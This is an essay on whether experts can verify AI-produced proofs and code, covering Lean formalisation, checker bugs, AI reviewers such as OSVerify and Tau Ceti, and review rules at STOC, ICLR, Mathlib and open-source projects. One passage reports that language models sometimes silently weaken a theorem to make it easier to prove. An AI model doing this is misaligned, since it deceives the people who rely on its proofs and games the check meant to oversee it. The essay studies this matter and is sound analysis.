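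Lean FRO applies the same division of labour to software in Hex, a family of libraries for computer algebra. People write the specifications, while AI agents write the programs and the proofs that they meet them. According to Lean FRO, the results are already competitive with the best unverified software. Algebra suits this approach well because even a very intricate program can have a simple specification. A fast program for factoring polynomials, for example, need only be required to return factors that multiply back to the original and can't be factored further. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, and keeping people in charge of the specification also guards against this.

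de Moura suggests a shortcut for cases where a specification is hard to write. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification, and AI can then write a fast version and prove that the two always agree. De Moura also describes an AI agent that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The agent proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, for files smaller than a gigabyte. That theorem takes three lines to state. But a pair of programs that merely copied their input would satisfy the same requirement, so the theorem alone does not establish that the files get any smaller. The project also ran zlib's existing tests.

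### Five minutes with a Lean file

Buzzard's post contains the clearest example of how much time this can save. On 11 July 2026 a mathematician named Akhil sent him a 12-page document with a purported answer from Sol, an OpenAI model, to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics generated by AI, and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later Akhil had a 1,076-line version written by Anthropic's Fable model. Buzzard scanned it to make sure it would not delete his files. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts, that it asserted the counterexample and that the proof compiled.

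Buzzard had recently missed a false claim while reading an AI-written exposition of some theory he needed, and a formalisation tool found an explicit counterexample to it. But his five-minute check relied on expertise, since he helps to maintain Mathlib and had once spent a week working on Grothendieck's question. Someone without that background might have compiled the file just as quickly without knowing whether the statement was the right one. The method makes existing experts much faster but does not increase the number of people who can judge the statement.

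Buzzard did somewhat more work to check a far larger proof, the one Anthropic released of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the proof and ran the standard checking tool. He also asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since a trick might be hidden there. The agent returned about 100 of the 13 million lines, and he inspected them and found only a harmless convenience.

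About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, discusses these manuscripts and argues that AI-generated Lean code is an important signal, but only after certain tests. As of mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on many of OpenAI's results. By then, a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Lean's kernel catches that kind of error, but one error is little evidence of how reliable the other papers are.

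The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came with a formal version. Willison (2026) quotes its discoverer, who worked with Claude, as saying that the two of them had formalised the arguments "without assumptions". If so, specialists checking whether the theorem is true can start with a short statement and the definition of the zeta function, though they still have to study the argument to learn why it is true.

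### Long specifications

Software specifications are seldom as short as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2009, seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers spent 20 person-years on a 200,000-line proof, and their top-level specification was about 4,900 lines long. The specification was about a fortieth as long as the proof, but more than half as long as the code. Reading the code was the realistic alternative to reading the specification, since nobody proposed to review the system by reading the proof.

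CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. Its central theorem, that the compiled program behaves as the original did, is brief, but understanding it requires knowing how C programs behave, and C is a complicated language. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, estimated that definitions of the languages involved made up about a tenth of the development, or some 4,200 lines, while the compiler's own algorithms made up 14%.

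But those definitions don't have to grow with the compiler, because the meaning of C stays the same even though a faster compiler may need far more code. The C compiler that AI agents built for Anthropic has 100,000 lines, yet its specification could be a definition of C that experts had already vetted. Reading specifications is therefore most useful where many programs implement the same stable standard, as in compilers, compression and cryptography.

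Reading only the specification saves the least work for something like a payroll system. Hundreds of rules on overtime, leave and tax would have to go into the specification, which might end up nearly as long as the program. The developers could prove a few of the most important properties, such as that nobody receives the same month's salary twice, and test the rest. Kleppmann accepts that reading and writing specifications takes expertise, and expects AI to help by translating them into ordinary language. Kleppmann thinks the risk that some subtleties may be lost in translation is manageable.

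### Faulty checkers

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could have accepted a proof of anything. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after the bug was reported.

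Reading only the statement would have given no warning, and Comparator did not protect against the bug either, as Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. An independently written checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, adds that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants.

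Lean FRO's main response is to use more checkers. It plans a routine command that rechecks a proof with every kernel shipped with Lean, including new ones that other developers have written independently. If the flaws in two kernels are unrelated, an honest mistake is very unlikely to get past both. Someone trying to cheat can look for one flaw in each, as Kumar did, but every additional kernel means another flaw to find and exploit in the same file. AI systems can help both attackers and defenders find these flaws. A few days before the Collatz episode, Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with help from an OpenAI model, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

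Errors in machine checking are also easier to correct than errors in refereeing. Once the developers have fixed a kernel, anyone with some computing time can use it to recheck old proofs. An editor who learns that a referee was careless can't easily repeat every review that referee wrote.

### Proofs that nobody understands

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis made a different complaint, about proofs that computer programs are correct. They expected these proofs to be so long and tedious that nobody would read them, explain them to a colleague or borrow their ideas, so the proofs would never go through the social process that mathematicians rely on. A proof of 13 million lines fits their description well.

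This argument has held up poorly as a claim about correctness. In the Kepler case, the social process failed to settle whether the proof was correct, and a formal proof later did. But mathematicians want more than correctness. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. An expert who has read only the statement of a theorem knows that it is true but may have learned nothing else.

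How much people need to understand a proof depends on what it is for. A hospital that relies on a verified program doesn't need to understand the proof, as long as the specification is right. Defenders of formal proof hope that machine checking will give mathematicians more time for the part that matters to them. Rothgang suggests that referees could concentrate on a paper's importance, techniques and presentation. Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an exposition that people can follow. The Next Web reports Buzzard's view that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing to the mathematics.

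*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written in response to OpenAI's October release, welcomes a large, coordinated effort but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Rushing could also weaken the short-statement argument. Buzzard could check the Grothendieck counterexample in five minutes because its statement used only concepts from Mathlib, a library that people had spent nine years writing and reviewing. If AI systems build later mathematics on definitions that no expert has examined, nobody will be able to check the statements in five minutes, even if they are short.

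## The case that AI reviewers can make the remaining judgments

Each new definition and statement needs a reviewer, but the reviewer may not have to be a person. People who hold the third view expect AI reviewers to take over many of the remaining judgments too, including whether a formal statement means what its author intended and whether a contribution is good enough to keep.

### Why criticism may be easier than creation

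Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. Nie and colleagues build on the same intuition, that a mathematician looking for a proof has to search through many possible approaches while a critic has only one attempt to examine. They suspect there is a similar gap between finding an error and judging one that someone has already alleged. Finding an error means searching the whole solution, while judging an alleged one only requires deciding whether that step fails and whether the failure matters.

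One of their test problems concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. A language model's solution included the claim that every cut must run right across the large rectangle, and expert annotators had marked the solution valid. The claim fails for a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is two rectangles side by side. The vertical cut stops at the centre of the square, where only the two lower rectangles have a corner, so the division obeys the rule. This counterexample takes some thought to find, but a reader can check it in seconds.

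To test the idea, Nie and colleagues had one model judge both whole solutions and individual alleged errors. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen bad item worse than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on alleged errors. The comparison isn't perfect, because people labelled the solutions while a stronger AI model labelled the alleged errors.

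Machine reviewers also don't tire, so they can examine the thousandth solution as closely as the first and recheck it as often as anyone will pay for. But repetition alone achieves little. When Nie and colleagues collected 64 verdicts on each whole solution instead of 16, the model caught no more invalid solutions on either of two benchmarks. To catch more, the model has to spend the extra computing time on a different task.

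This argument is stronger for letting AI reviewers reject solutions than for letting them approve solutions. One confirmed error is enough to reject a solution, but a reviewer that finds no errors may have missed one.

### How OSVerify searches for errors

OSVerify, the filter that Nie and colleagues built, turns the argument into a procedure.

1. A language model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is already simple enough. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters.
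2. For each piece, the model reads the problem and the full solution, concentrates on that piece, and lists any errors it suspects. When it examines the whole, it also considers whether the solution answers the question. If the task is to find the largest possible value, for instance, exhibiting a large value is not enough without a proof that nothing larger is possible.
3. A validator, which is another call to a language model, takes one alleged error at a time. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial enough to invalidate the solution, and it repeats this judgment 16 times.
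4. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any single alleged error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the model flags three possible errors, which receive 2, 5 and 13 votes. The score is the highest count, 13, so a threshold of 12 would reject the solution. Doubtful errors don't add up to a rejection, however many there are, because their votes are not combined.

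The threshold determines how much valid work the filter rejects. In one trial, Nie and colleagues used 100 valid solutions to competition problems to set the threshold for a target false-rejection rate of 5%. The resulting threshold was 16 votes out of 16. With that threshold, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 new invalid solutions and 2 of 50 new valid ones. They also calibrated a simpler method, called voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times and the filter counts the votes to reject. At the same target rate, voting rejected no solutions.

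### How much work it saves

The main experiments used weak models to imitate problems too hard for a model to solve reliably. The models had no reference solutions or proof checker. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For the last column, Nie and colleagues trained the validator on examples of substantial and harmless errors.

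| Test | Valid / invalid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | With trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 50 / 58 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 37 / 163 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35 / 59 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Averaged over the three tests, OSVerify sent people 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. The reduction was smallest on research problems, where experts need it most. If 5% of candidates were valid, then at the rates measured on research problems, experts would review about 9 candidates per valid result instead of 14.

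These percentages are less certain than they look. With 35 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows only one false rejection, and the thresholds behind the table were set on the same solutions used to score the filter. In Putnam100, the valid solutions were official and the invalid ones came from language models, so differences in style may have helped the filter. The gain also depended on the model. With GPT-5 mini, another weak model, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions by 16% to 59%, depending on the test. Still, the basic method worked in the trial with a separately chosen threshold, and it beat voting when both used the same amount of computing.

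### Mistakes in research papers

For research papers, Nie and colleagues switched to frontier models and ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. It also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed that mistake.

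The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived correction, so a filter that rejected papers for mistakes of this kind would have thrown out 11 essentially correct results. Whether that counts as false rejection depends on what the filter is for. An editor may want every flawed draft sent back, while someone searching for discoveries would want to keep them. Nie and colleagues similarly expect the line between minor and substantial errors to differ between a proof sketch and a production system. People have to draw that line before the validator can apply it.

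They also paired OSVerify with an AI system that writes proofs, and the combination settled three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several areas of number theory. They did not use a proof checker. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and human experts then confirmed them. The third conjecture came from earlier work in which Shurui Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, and a colleague had proved it only under extra assumptions. Liu later rewrote the AI system's proof for publication. So people still chose the problem, confirmed the answer and explained it to other mathematicians, although OSVerify had filtered out many failed attempts for them.

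### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti, a Lean mathematics library built on Mathlib, leaves more of the work to AI. AI agents write all the code, and AI reviewers decide whether to accept it. Lean FRO's *About* dates the library's launch to July 2026.

Mathematicians write the roadmaps, which set out the definitions and theorems that an area of mathematics needs. Other people review every change to the roadmaps. An agent picks a target and submits a pull request. Programs check that the code compiles, follows the style rules and uses no forbidden axioms. AI reviewers then compare the contribution with public rubrics and approve it, ask for changes or block it. The agent can revise its work or contest the verdict. For now, contributors start these reviews themselves, because the project has switched off the system that launched them automatically.

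People also write the rubrics, which cover scope, correctness, reuse, attribution, interface design, generality, placement, naming, documentation, proof quality and the retirement of old code. Reviewers following them look for formal statements that don't express the intended mathematics, statements that hold only because nothing satisfies their conditions, and proofs that only move a difficulty elsewhere. The rubrics therefore cover faithfulness and fit, which the kernel cannot assess.

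Tau Ceti's library has grown quickly. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 6.5 million lines and 366,101 declarations (theorems, definitions and similar items) in November 2026. Mathlib had 2.4 million lines and 254,173 declarations after nine years. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes another archive that AI agents maintain, attributes Mathlib's slower, linear growth to strict human review. But not all of Tau Ceti's material is new. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) mentions one topic for which Tau Ceti imported much of its code from an existing project.

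Speed would matter little if others could not build on the result. Asher and Pellegrino compared several features of the code that affect reuse.

| | Mathlib | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate facts proved inside each theorem's proof, where nothing else can use them | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Declarations marked private, so that no other file can use them | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Theorems that need three or more inputs spelled out | 23% | 44% |
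| Declarations that another file uses | 29% | 42% |

The first three rows suggest that Tau Ceti's code is harder to reuse, but the last suggests that its files share a good deal. Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs also has 0.89 intermediate facts per theorem, so that difference may reflect a proof's purpose more than its author. Purpose doesn't explain the second and third rows, where the archive resembles the rest of Mathlib. Of the four AI-generated libraries compared, Tau Ceti was one of the two that structure proofs most like Mathlib. Its reviewers may deserve some credit for that, but the libraries differ in too many other ways to tell. Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether any of these figures measures what maintainers mean by quality.

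### When AI reviewers keep objecting

Clason and colleagues adapted Tau Ceti's code-quality rubrics to review AutoIP, their AI-written Lean library on inverse problems, which involve working back from measurements to their cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections. Claude Opus 5, which had written the code, acted on slightly more than half and rejected the rest. In a separate session, Claude then reviewed the revised library against the same rubrics and raised more than 450 new objections.

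A reviewer that always finds something else to change never signals that the work is finished. Tau Ceti's reviewers may do better because they judge one pull request at a time, whereas Clason and colleagues asked for a review of the entire library. But the episode shows that a written rubric alone doesn't produce a stable standard for things like naming and generality. Human reviewers disagree about these things too, and a maintainer eventually settles the question.

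The AI reviewers were more consistent when judging whether a formal statement matched its original in prose. Claude Opus 5 judged 17 of 224 items to be mismatches. Clason and colleagues then reorganised the library so that each item had its own file, with one statement to compare with one passage of text. Three later rounds by Claude Opus 5.5, each covering more than 200 items, found one mismatch in total. The newer model may account for part of the improvement, but the result fits the reasoning behind OSVerify that AI reviewers are more dependable when they have one specific question to answer. The result does not establish that the remaining statements are faithful, because successive versions of a model could miss the same fault.

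Fit also depends on who will use the work. Tau Ceti includes the Moore–Penrose inverse, which gives the best approximate solution to a system of equations that has no exact one. Clason and colleagues built another version because the form Tau Ceti uses, though not wrong, cannot express the infinite-dimensional problems that most interest them. A reviewer with a rubric on generality can ask whether a definition is broad enough, but answering requires knowing what specialists will want from it.

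### AI reviewers for ordinary code

Most software has no formal specification, so an AI code reviewer has to infer what the program should do. Hyrax (2026) sells one that reads the entire code base before it evaluates a change. Its reviews cover security, code quality, reliability, interfaces and data, operations, and user experience. When it proposes a fix, it runs 13 verification steps and then submits the fix as a pull request for a person to merge or reject.

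Hyrax claims that human attention then no longer limits capacity. That would be true only if the person could rightly approve each fix almost at a glance, and the number of steps doesn't show how many faults they catch. Hyrax suggests two better measures of a team's progress: the time from when a change is ready for review to when someone merges it, and how often developers have to undo changes that AI agents worked on. Shorter waits with no rise in reversals would be good evidence that the tool saves expert time, but shorter waits alone might mean that people had begun approving changes without properly checking them.

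Atlas' *Evaluation Rubrics and Benchmarks for AI Code Review* (2026), a compilation from June, cites an independent test on 1,000 manually verified pull requests in which the best AI reviewer had an F1 score of about 19%. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's comments that are right with the share of real faults it finds. A score of 19% could mean that about one comment in five is right and the reviewer finds about one fault in five, or that it finds four fifths of the faults but eight of every nine comments are false alarms. Vendors' own benchmarks give figures from 51% to 82%. Newer models have probably improved on the June result, but the gap is a reason to distrust any score that a vendor reports on a test it designed.

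Developers have to read a false alarm before they can dismiss it, so a review tool can find real faults and still leave them with more to read. Atlas also cites a study of 13 review agents on 3,109 real pull requests. For 12 of the agents, less than 60% of the output was useful.

### What would be left for people

The builders of these systems still expect to need experts. Nie and colleagues regard expert review as essential for establishing that a result is valid. Tau Ceti's organisers expect people to work mainly on designing roadmaps, which they say will take deep expertise in every subject. They leave curating and understanding mathematics to people working on libraries like Mathlib. One roadmap can direct thousands of contributions, so output is already no longer tied to the number of hours experts work.

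Experts could stop reading individual results only if they had good reason to trust whatever the AI reviewers accept. How good the reviewers must be depends heavily on how much of the work they receive is valid. Suppose people want 99% of accepted results to be valid, and the reviewers wrongly reject 5% of valid ones. If only 5% of candidates are valid, the reviewers can accept no more than about one in 2,000 of the invalid ones. If 90% are valid, they can accept about one in twelve of the invalid ones. Better AI authors may therefore do as much as better AI reviewers to make human reading unnecessary, provided the remaining errors don't become harder to spot.

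Tau Ceti's organisers call AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, and hope to establish trust by proving more theorems with them and connecting them to other parts of mathematics. If a definition of prime numbers wrongly included 1, for example, an agent would fail to prove that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, since 6 would equal both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. Using the definition exposes this kind of mistake without an expert having to read it. Use is less likely to expose a theorem that is narrower than intended, because nothing contradicts the theorem and the gap appears only when someone needs the missing case.

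Judging whether research is worthwhile seems the hardest part of review to hand over to AI. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers publish a package of claims, code, raw results and failed attempts, which AI agents can check more easily than a paper. An agent can try to reproduce an experiment without seeing the original results, so it can't copy them. In their tests, agents succeeded in 64.4% of reproductions when given these packages, compared with 57.4% when given the paper and its code. With agents doing this checking, human reviewers would be free to concentrate on significance, novelty and taste.

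But the packages also record each time a researcher accepts, rejects or revises an AI system's suggestion, and Liu and colleagues see those records as training data on what makes good research. If that works, AI reviewers could also learn to imitate experts' taste, though they would learn it from past choices, which may be a poor guide in a new field or where experts disagree.

Having people check the AI reviewers instead of the work may be the most promising way to save expert time. Tau Ceti keeps an archive of its AI reviews and has prototypes in which human and AI judges compare rival reviews of the same contribution. Similarly, OSVerify's threshold is set using 100 valid solutions and could then be applied to any number of similar candidates. But if only 5% of AI-generated candidates are valid, experts have to examine about 2,000 to find those 100. Published human proofs are easier to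 get, but a threshold that rarely rejects them may reject far more of the valid proofs that machines write.

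## The case that rules and incentives can close the gap

People who hold the fourth view blame the shortage of expert time on how communities organise review. Anyone can submit as much work as they like for free, while the experts who read it get little in return. If submitting cost more, or reviewing were better rewarded, the existing experts might be able to keep up.

### Cheap to submit, costly to review

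Andrew Lamb helps run Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) explains that preparing a pull request used to take substantial effort, which showed that the author cared about the project and deserved a careful review. AI coding agents have removed most of that effort. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts submitted more than 500. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October.

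Robertson (2026), in *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?*, imagines an author who drafts a patch with AI in five minutes and a reviewer who spends half an hour deciding what to test. At those rates, an author who works for eight hours produces 96 patches and creates 48 hours of reviewing. If the author also had to spend half an hour explaining each patch, the same day would produce about 14 patches and seven hours of reviewing. Many of the proposed rules work by making each submission take more of the author's time.

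Reviewing has also become less rewarding. The developers of Godot, a free game engine, find it tedious but worthwhile when it teaches a newcomer who may become a maintainer, and demoralising when their comments go to a machine. In universities, the problem is which work counts towards a career. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends changing academic incentives as the relative value of different kinds of work changes. It also warns that some of its suggestions may temporarily add to the burden on faculty.

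AI made the shortage of reviewers worse but did not create it. In *mathlib organization*, Commelin (2022) told Mathlib's users in September 2022 that the library had been struggling with its queue for some time. Godot's developers say they also had too few reviewers before AI but had managed to ignore the problem. Even a rule that kept out every careless AI submission might only return these projects to their earlier shortage.

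### Reviewers who decline

Silverchair, which runs the manuscript system ScholarOne, found in its data that the pool of potential reviewers grew 54% between 2018 and 2025. But according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled.

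Suppose a journal had 1,000 reviewers in 2018 and sent 1,000 invitations, 430 of which were accepted. If it followed the general trend, it would now have 1,540 reviewers and send at least 2,000 invitations, about 440 of which would be accepted. It would have about 50% more reviewers but roughly the same number of acceptances, so each reviewer would accept about a third fewer invitations on average. This calculation is rough, because the figures cover slightly different years and some people listed in a database may not be qualified to review. Still, it suggests that reviewers' unwillingness to accept invitations is a bigger problem for journals than a lack of reviewers.

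Editors could save some of the time they spend securing reviews by choosing better whom to invite, even if the pool of experts doesn't grow. Silverchair found that the methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, and that asking someone they already have a relationship with works best. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia are also more likely to accept than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each review they secure. For every 100 invitations, they spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer. That comes to about 18 days per review secured, although an editor can wait for several people at once.

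Organisers can still recruit experts for a small and unusual project. First Proof's organisers, for example, found 30 referees for the 39 submissions in its second round. At the same ratio, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would need about 555 referees, and that many experts probably wouldn't volunteer to read papers they had not asked for.

### Authors who must review

A conference can deal with unwillingness to review by making reviewing a condition of submitting. If every paper needs three reviews and one of its authors must write three, the supply of reviews keeps pace with demand. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, introduced such a requirement for 2025. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that submissions rose 59.8% that year while the number of reviewers more than doubled. ICLR therefore had at least a quarter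 more reviewers per paper than the year before. Comparing two years can't prove that the rule caused the increase, but such a large jump in the rule's first year is hard to explain otherwise.

The requirement did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend decisions. Their number rose by only 31.9%, so the load on each grew from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. Gan and Gan found the same pattern at NeurIPS. More reviewers may even add to an area chair's work, since the chair has to reconcile the extra reports when they conflict.

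That shortage has probably become much worse. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, puts ICLR's submissions at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. At 14.1 submissions per area chair, ICLR would have needed about 850 area chairs in 2025 and would need about 4,250 for 2027. Drafting authors as reviewers can keep up with this growth because more papers bring more authors, but a conference can't produce five times as many people with long experience of judging research in two years. It has to give each area chair more papers or appoint people with less experience.

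If a conference enforces compulsory reviewing by rejecting papers whose authors failed to review, it will lose some good work. Some of the people it compels to review will be beginners, and others will do as little as they can get away with, so verification capacity may not grow as much as the number of reviewers.

### Mathlib's reviewers and maintainers

The number of senior people at Mathlib has also grown more slowly than the work, according to counts Rothgang gave in talks in October 2025 and August 2026.

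| | October 2025 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 230,000 | 285,000 | +24% |
| Reviewers, including maintainers | 53 | 60 | +13% |
| Maintainers, who make the final decision | 26 | 28 | +8% |
| Theorems per maintainer | 8,850 | 10,180 | +15% |

The number of maintainers has barely changed for longer than that. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) reports that there were already 28 in early 2025. But the table doesn't prove a shortage, because reviewers accepted the extra 55,000 theorems. The time contributors spend waiting is better evidence.

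In its roadmap for October 2025 to September 2026, the Mathlib Initiative, a philanthropic programme that supports the library, called the review queue the "primary constraint" on Mathlib's growth. About 300 pull requests were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks. The Initiative planned to build a professional editorial team of research mathematicians to sort incoming requests, do first reviews and pass each request to a suitable expert. Its target was to answer 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026. It is unclear whether Mathlib met that target, but the quarterly reports on response times that the Initiative promised would show whether it did.

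The length of the queue would not show whether contributors were getting better service. If 300 requests wait two weeks on average, reviewers must be answering about 150 a week. If twice as many requests arrived and reviewers responded by answering 300 a week, the queue could still hold 300 requests, but the average wait would fall to one week.

Mathlib has also tried to get more out of its existing reviewers. Experienced reviewers approve about a third of accepted changes before a maintainer sees them, which leaves maintainers less to do. A program assigns requests to reviewers according to their expertise and spare capacity, so that one person is responsible for each. These assignments revealed areas of mathematics with no suitable reviewer, a gap not visible in the total of 60. Other programs, called linters, enforce rules on naming and layout. As Baanen and colleagues explain, this lets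 reviewers concentrate on harder questions. *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites the queue as the reason for testing whether AI models can predict Mathlib's decisions.

Rothgang argues that Mathlib can grow only if its reviewer base does, and advertises a training camp for reviewers in January 2027. Training is the most direct way to add verification capacity, but it first takes time from the experienced people who are already overloaded.

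### Limits and videos at STOC

STOC's programme committee adopted several rules as experiments for the 2027 conference. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names and make their papers public, so that they take responsibility for what they submit and don't send in unfinished drafts. Public papers also let reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. Finally, an author must record a video explaining the work.

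The cap of five papers per author forces someone with thirty AI-generated papers to choose the best ones, but it doesn't limit the total, because a thousand newcomers can still submit one each. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list reached 1,665, nearly 17 per committee member. Some of those papers may have dropped out since, because the count came before the video deadline.

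The cap may have prevented an even larger flood. The list names every author, so anyone could check by counting how many people reached the limit of five. If hardly anyone did, the cap made little difference, but if hundreds did, many of them probably held work back.

The video is a more interesting idea because it tests whether the author understands the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes by an author who appears on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but if the talk is poor, they may reject the paper without considering its technical merits. An author with five AI-generated papers has to learn to explain all five. Watching every video would take the committee about 690 hours, or seven hours per member, far less than reading the papers would take.

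This rule will probably turn away some correct and important results because their authors are nervous, speaking in a second language or bad at giving talks. STOC can defend that, since one purpose of the conference is for researchers to explain their work to each other, and a talk by someone who can't answer questions has little value there. The rule would make less sense for a journal, which publishes only the paper. The video may also become a weaker test over time. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides and organise the talk, and a confident speaker could read out a script without understanding much of it.

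STOC's call for papers allows authors to request exceptions to any of the rules, which should prevent some unfair rejections but also make more work for the committee's chair. Other theorists have not yet settled on a policy. FOCS, a similar conference, discussed changes to its review process in November, and *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is collecting opinions until January 2027.

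### Limits on outside contributors

Open-source projects have no submission deadline, so their rules apply all year. In 2026 Godot announced that contributors with three or fewer accepted pull requests would need a maintainer's permission before proposing new features or major restructuring. These new contributors can still fix bugs and improve the documentation, which the developers hope will teach them the code. Godot also bans autonomous AI agents and plans to forbid using AI to write substantial pieces of code, because its developers doubt that heavy users of AI understand their code well enough to fix it.

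DataFusion limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time. Its maintainers also close pull requests from unsupervised agents and from prolific authors who ignore comments or answer them with unedited AI text. Modular's *Updating our contribution process for the Mojo stdlib* describes a gentler rule for the standard library of the Mojo programming language. Contributors must open a discussion before they submit any substantial change, so they learn whether the team wants the change and has time to review it before they do the work.

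Some projects, such as Pi, go further and automatically close requests from strangers. A project could also refuse outside code altogether. In an invented example, established contributors send 1,000 requests, 500 of them worth accepting, and newcomers send another 1,000, 50 of them worth accepting. Reviewing everything takes 2,000 reviews to find 550 good changes, or about 3.6 reviews for each. Reviewing only the established contributors' requests takes 1,000 reviews to find 500, or 2 for each. Refusing newcomers therefore nearly halves the number of reviews per good change, but it also rejects 50 of the 550 good changes, a false-rejection rate of about 9%.

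The 9% leaves out the newcomers who would have become maintainers, so refusing outside code is less attractive than it may look. A project that does so could run smoothly for years and then have nobody ready to replace the people who leave. This is why Godot wants to keep newcomers working on smaller tasks. A ban on AI-written code also excludes good code from careful people, and enforcing it depends partly on contributors' honesty.

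The number of open requests at DataFusion is still climbing, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change, but a change to testing helped quickly. During the autumn, automated tests sometimes waited more than seven hours to start because the project ran them for every contributor. Contributors must now run the tests on their own computing allowance, and the wait has fallen to minutes. Lamb has also begun asking authors to make their changes clearer before acceptance. In one case, the author did extra work to reduce a proposal from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 that showed plainly what would change, which will save work for everyone who reads the code later.

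Filtering out poor submissions won't necessarily increase the number accepted. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has received many more pull requests from both regular and new contributors, but the project's post *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) shows that acceptances have not kept up. The post suggests that many of the new requests may be poor and that reviewer capacity may already have been limiting acceptances. If so, a filter would help the volunteers who sort incoming requests, but good changes would still wait for the same few reviewers.

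### Paid reviewers

Robertson cites figures from the PHP Foundation, which pays contractors to work on the programming language PHP. In 2025 the contractors reviewed or commented on 1,685 pull requests from the community, or about 32 a week. Paid contractors can evidently handle a large volume. The figure doesn't show how many of those requests volunteers would have reviewed anyway, or how many received only a brief comment.

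Paying reviewers helps more when experts are unwilling to review than when experts are scarce. A volunteer who already knows a project's code and reviews it for four hours a week might review for forty if the project paid a salary. In a narrow branch of mathematics, there may be nobody to hire, and paying one of its few experts to review takes that person away from research. Paying per report also gives reviewers a reason to hurry, and unpaid colleagues may begin to wonder why they work for nothing.

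Robertson suggests that before setting a budget, funders ask maintainers where patches wait longest. If the patches are waiting for a final decision, as they often are at Mathlib, hiring more people to write first reviews could simply lengthen the queue for maintainers.

### A library that skips human review

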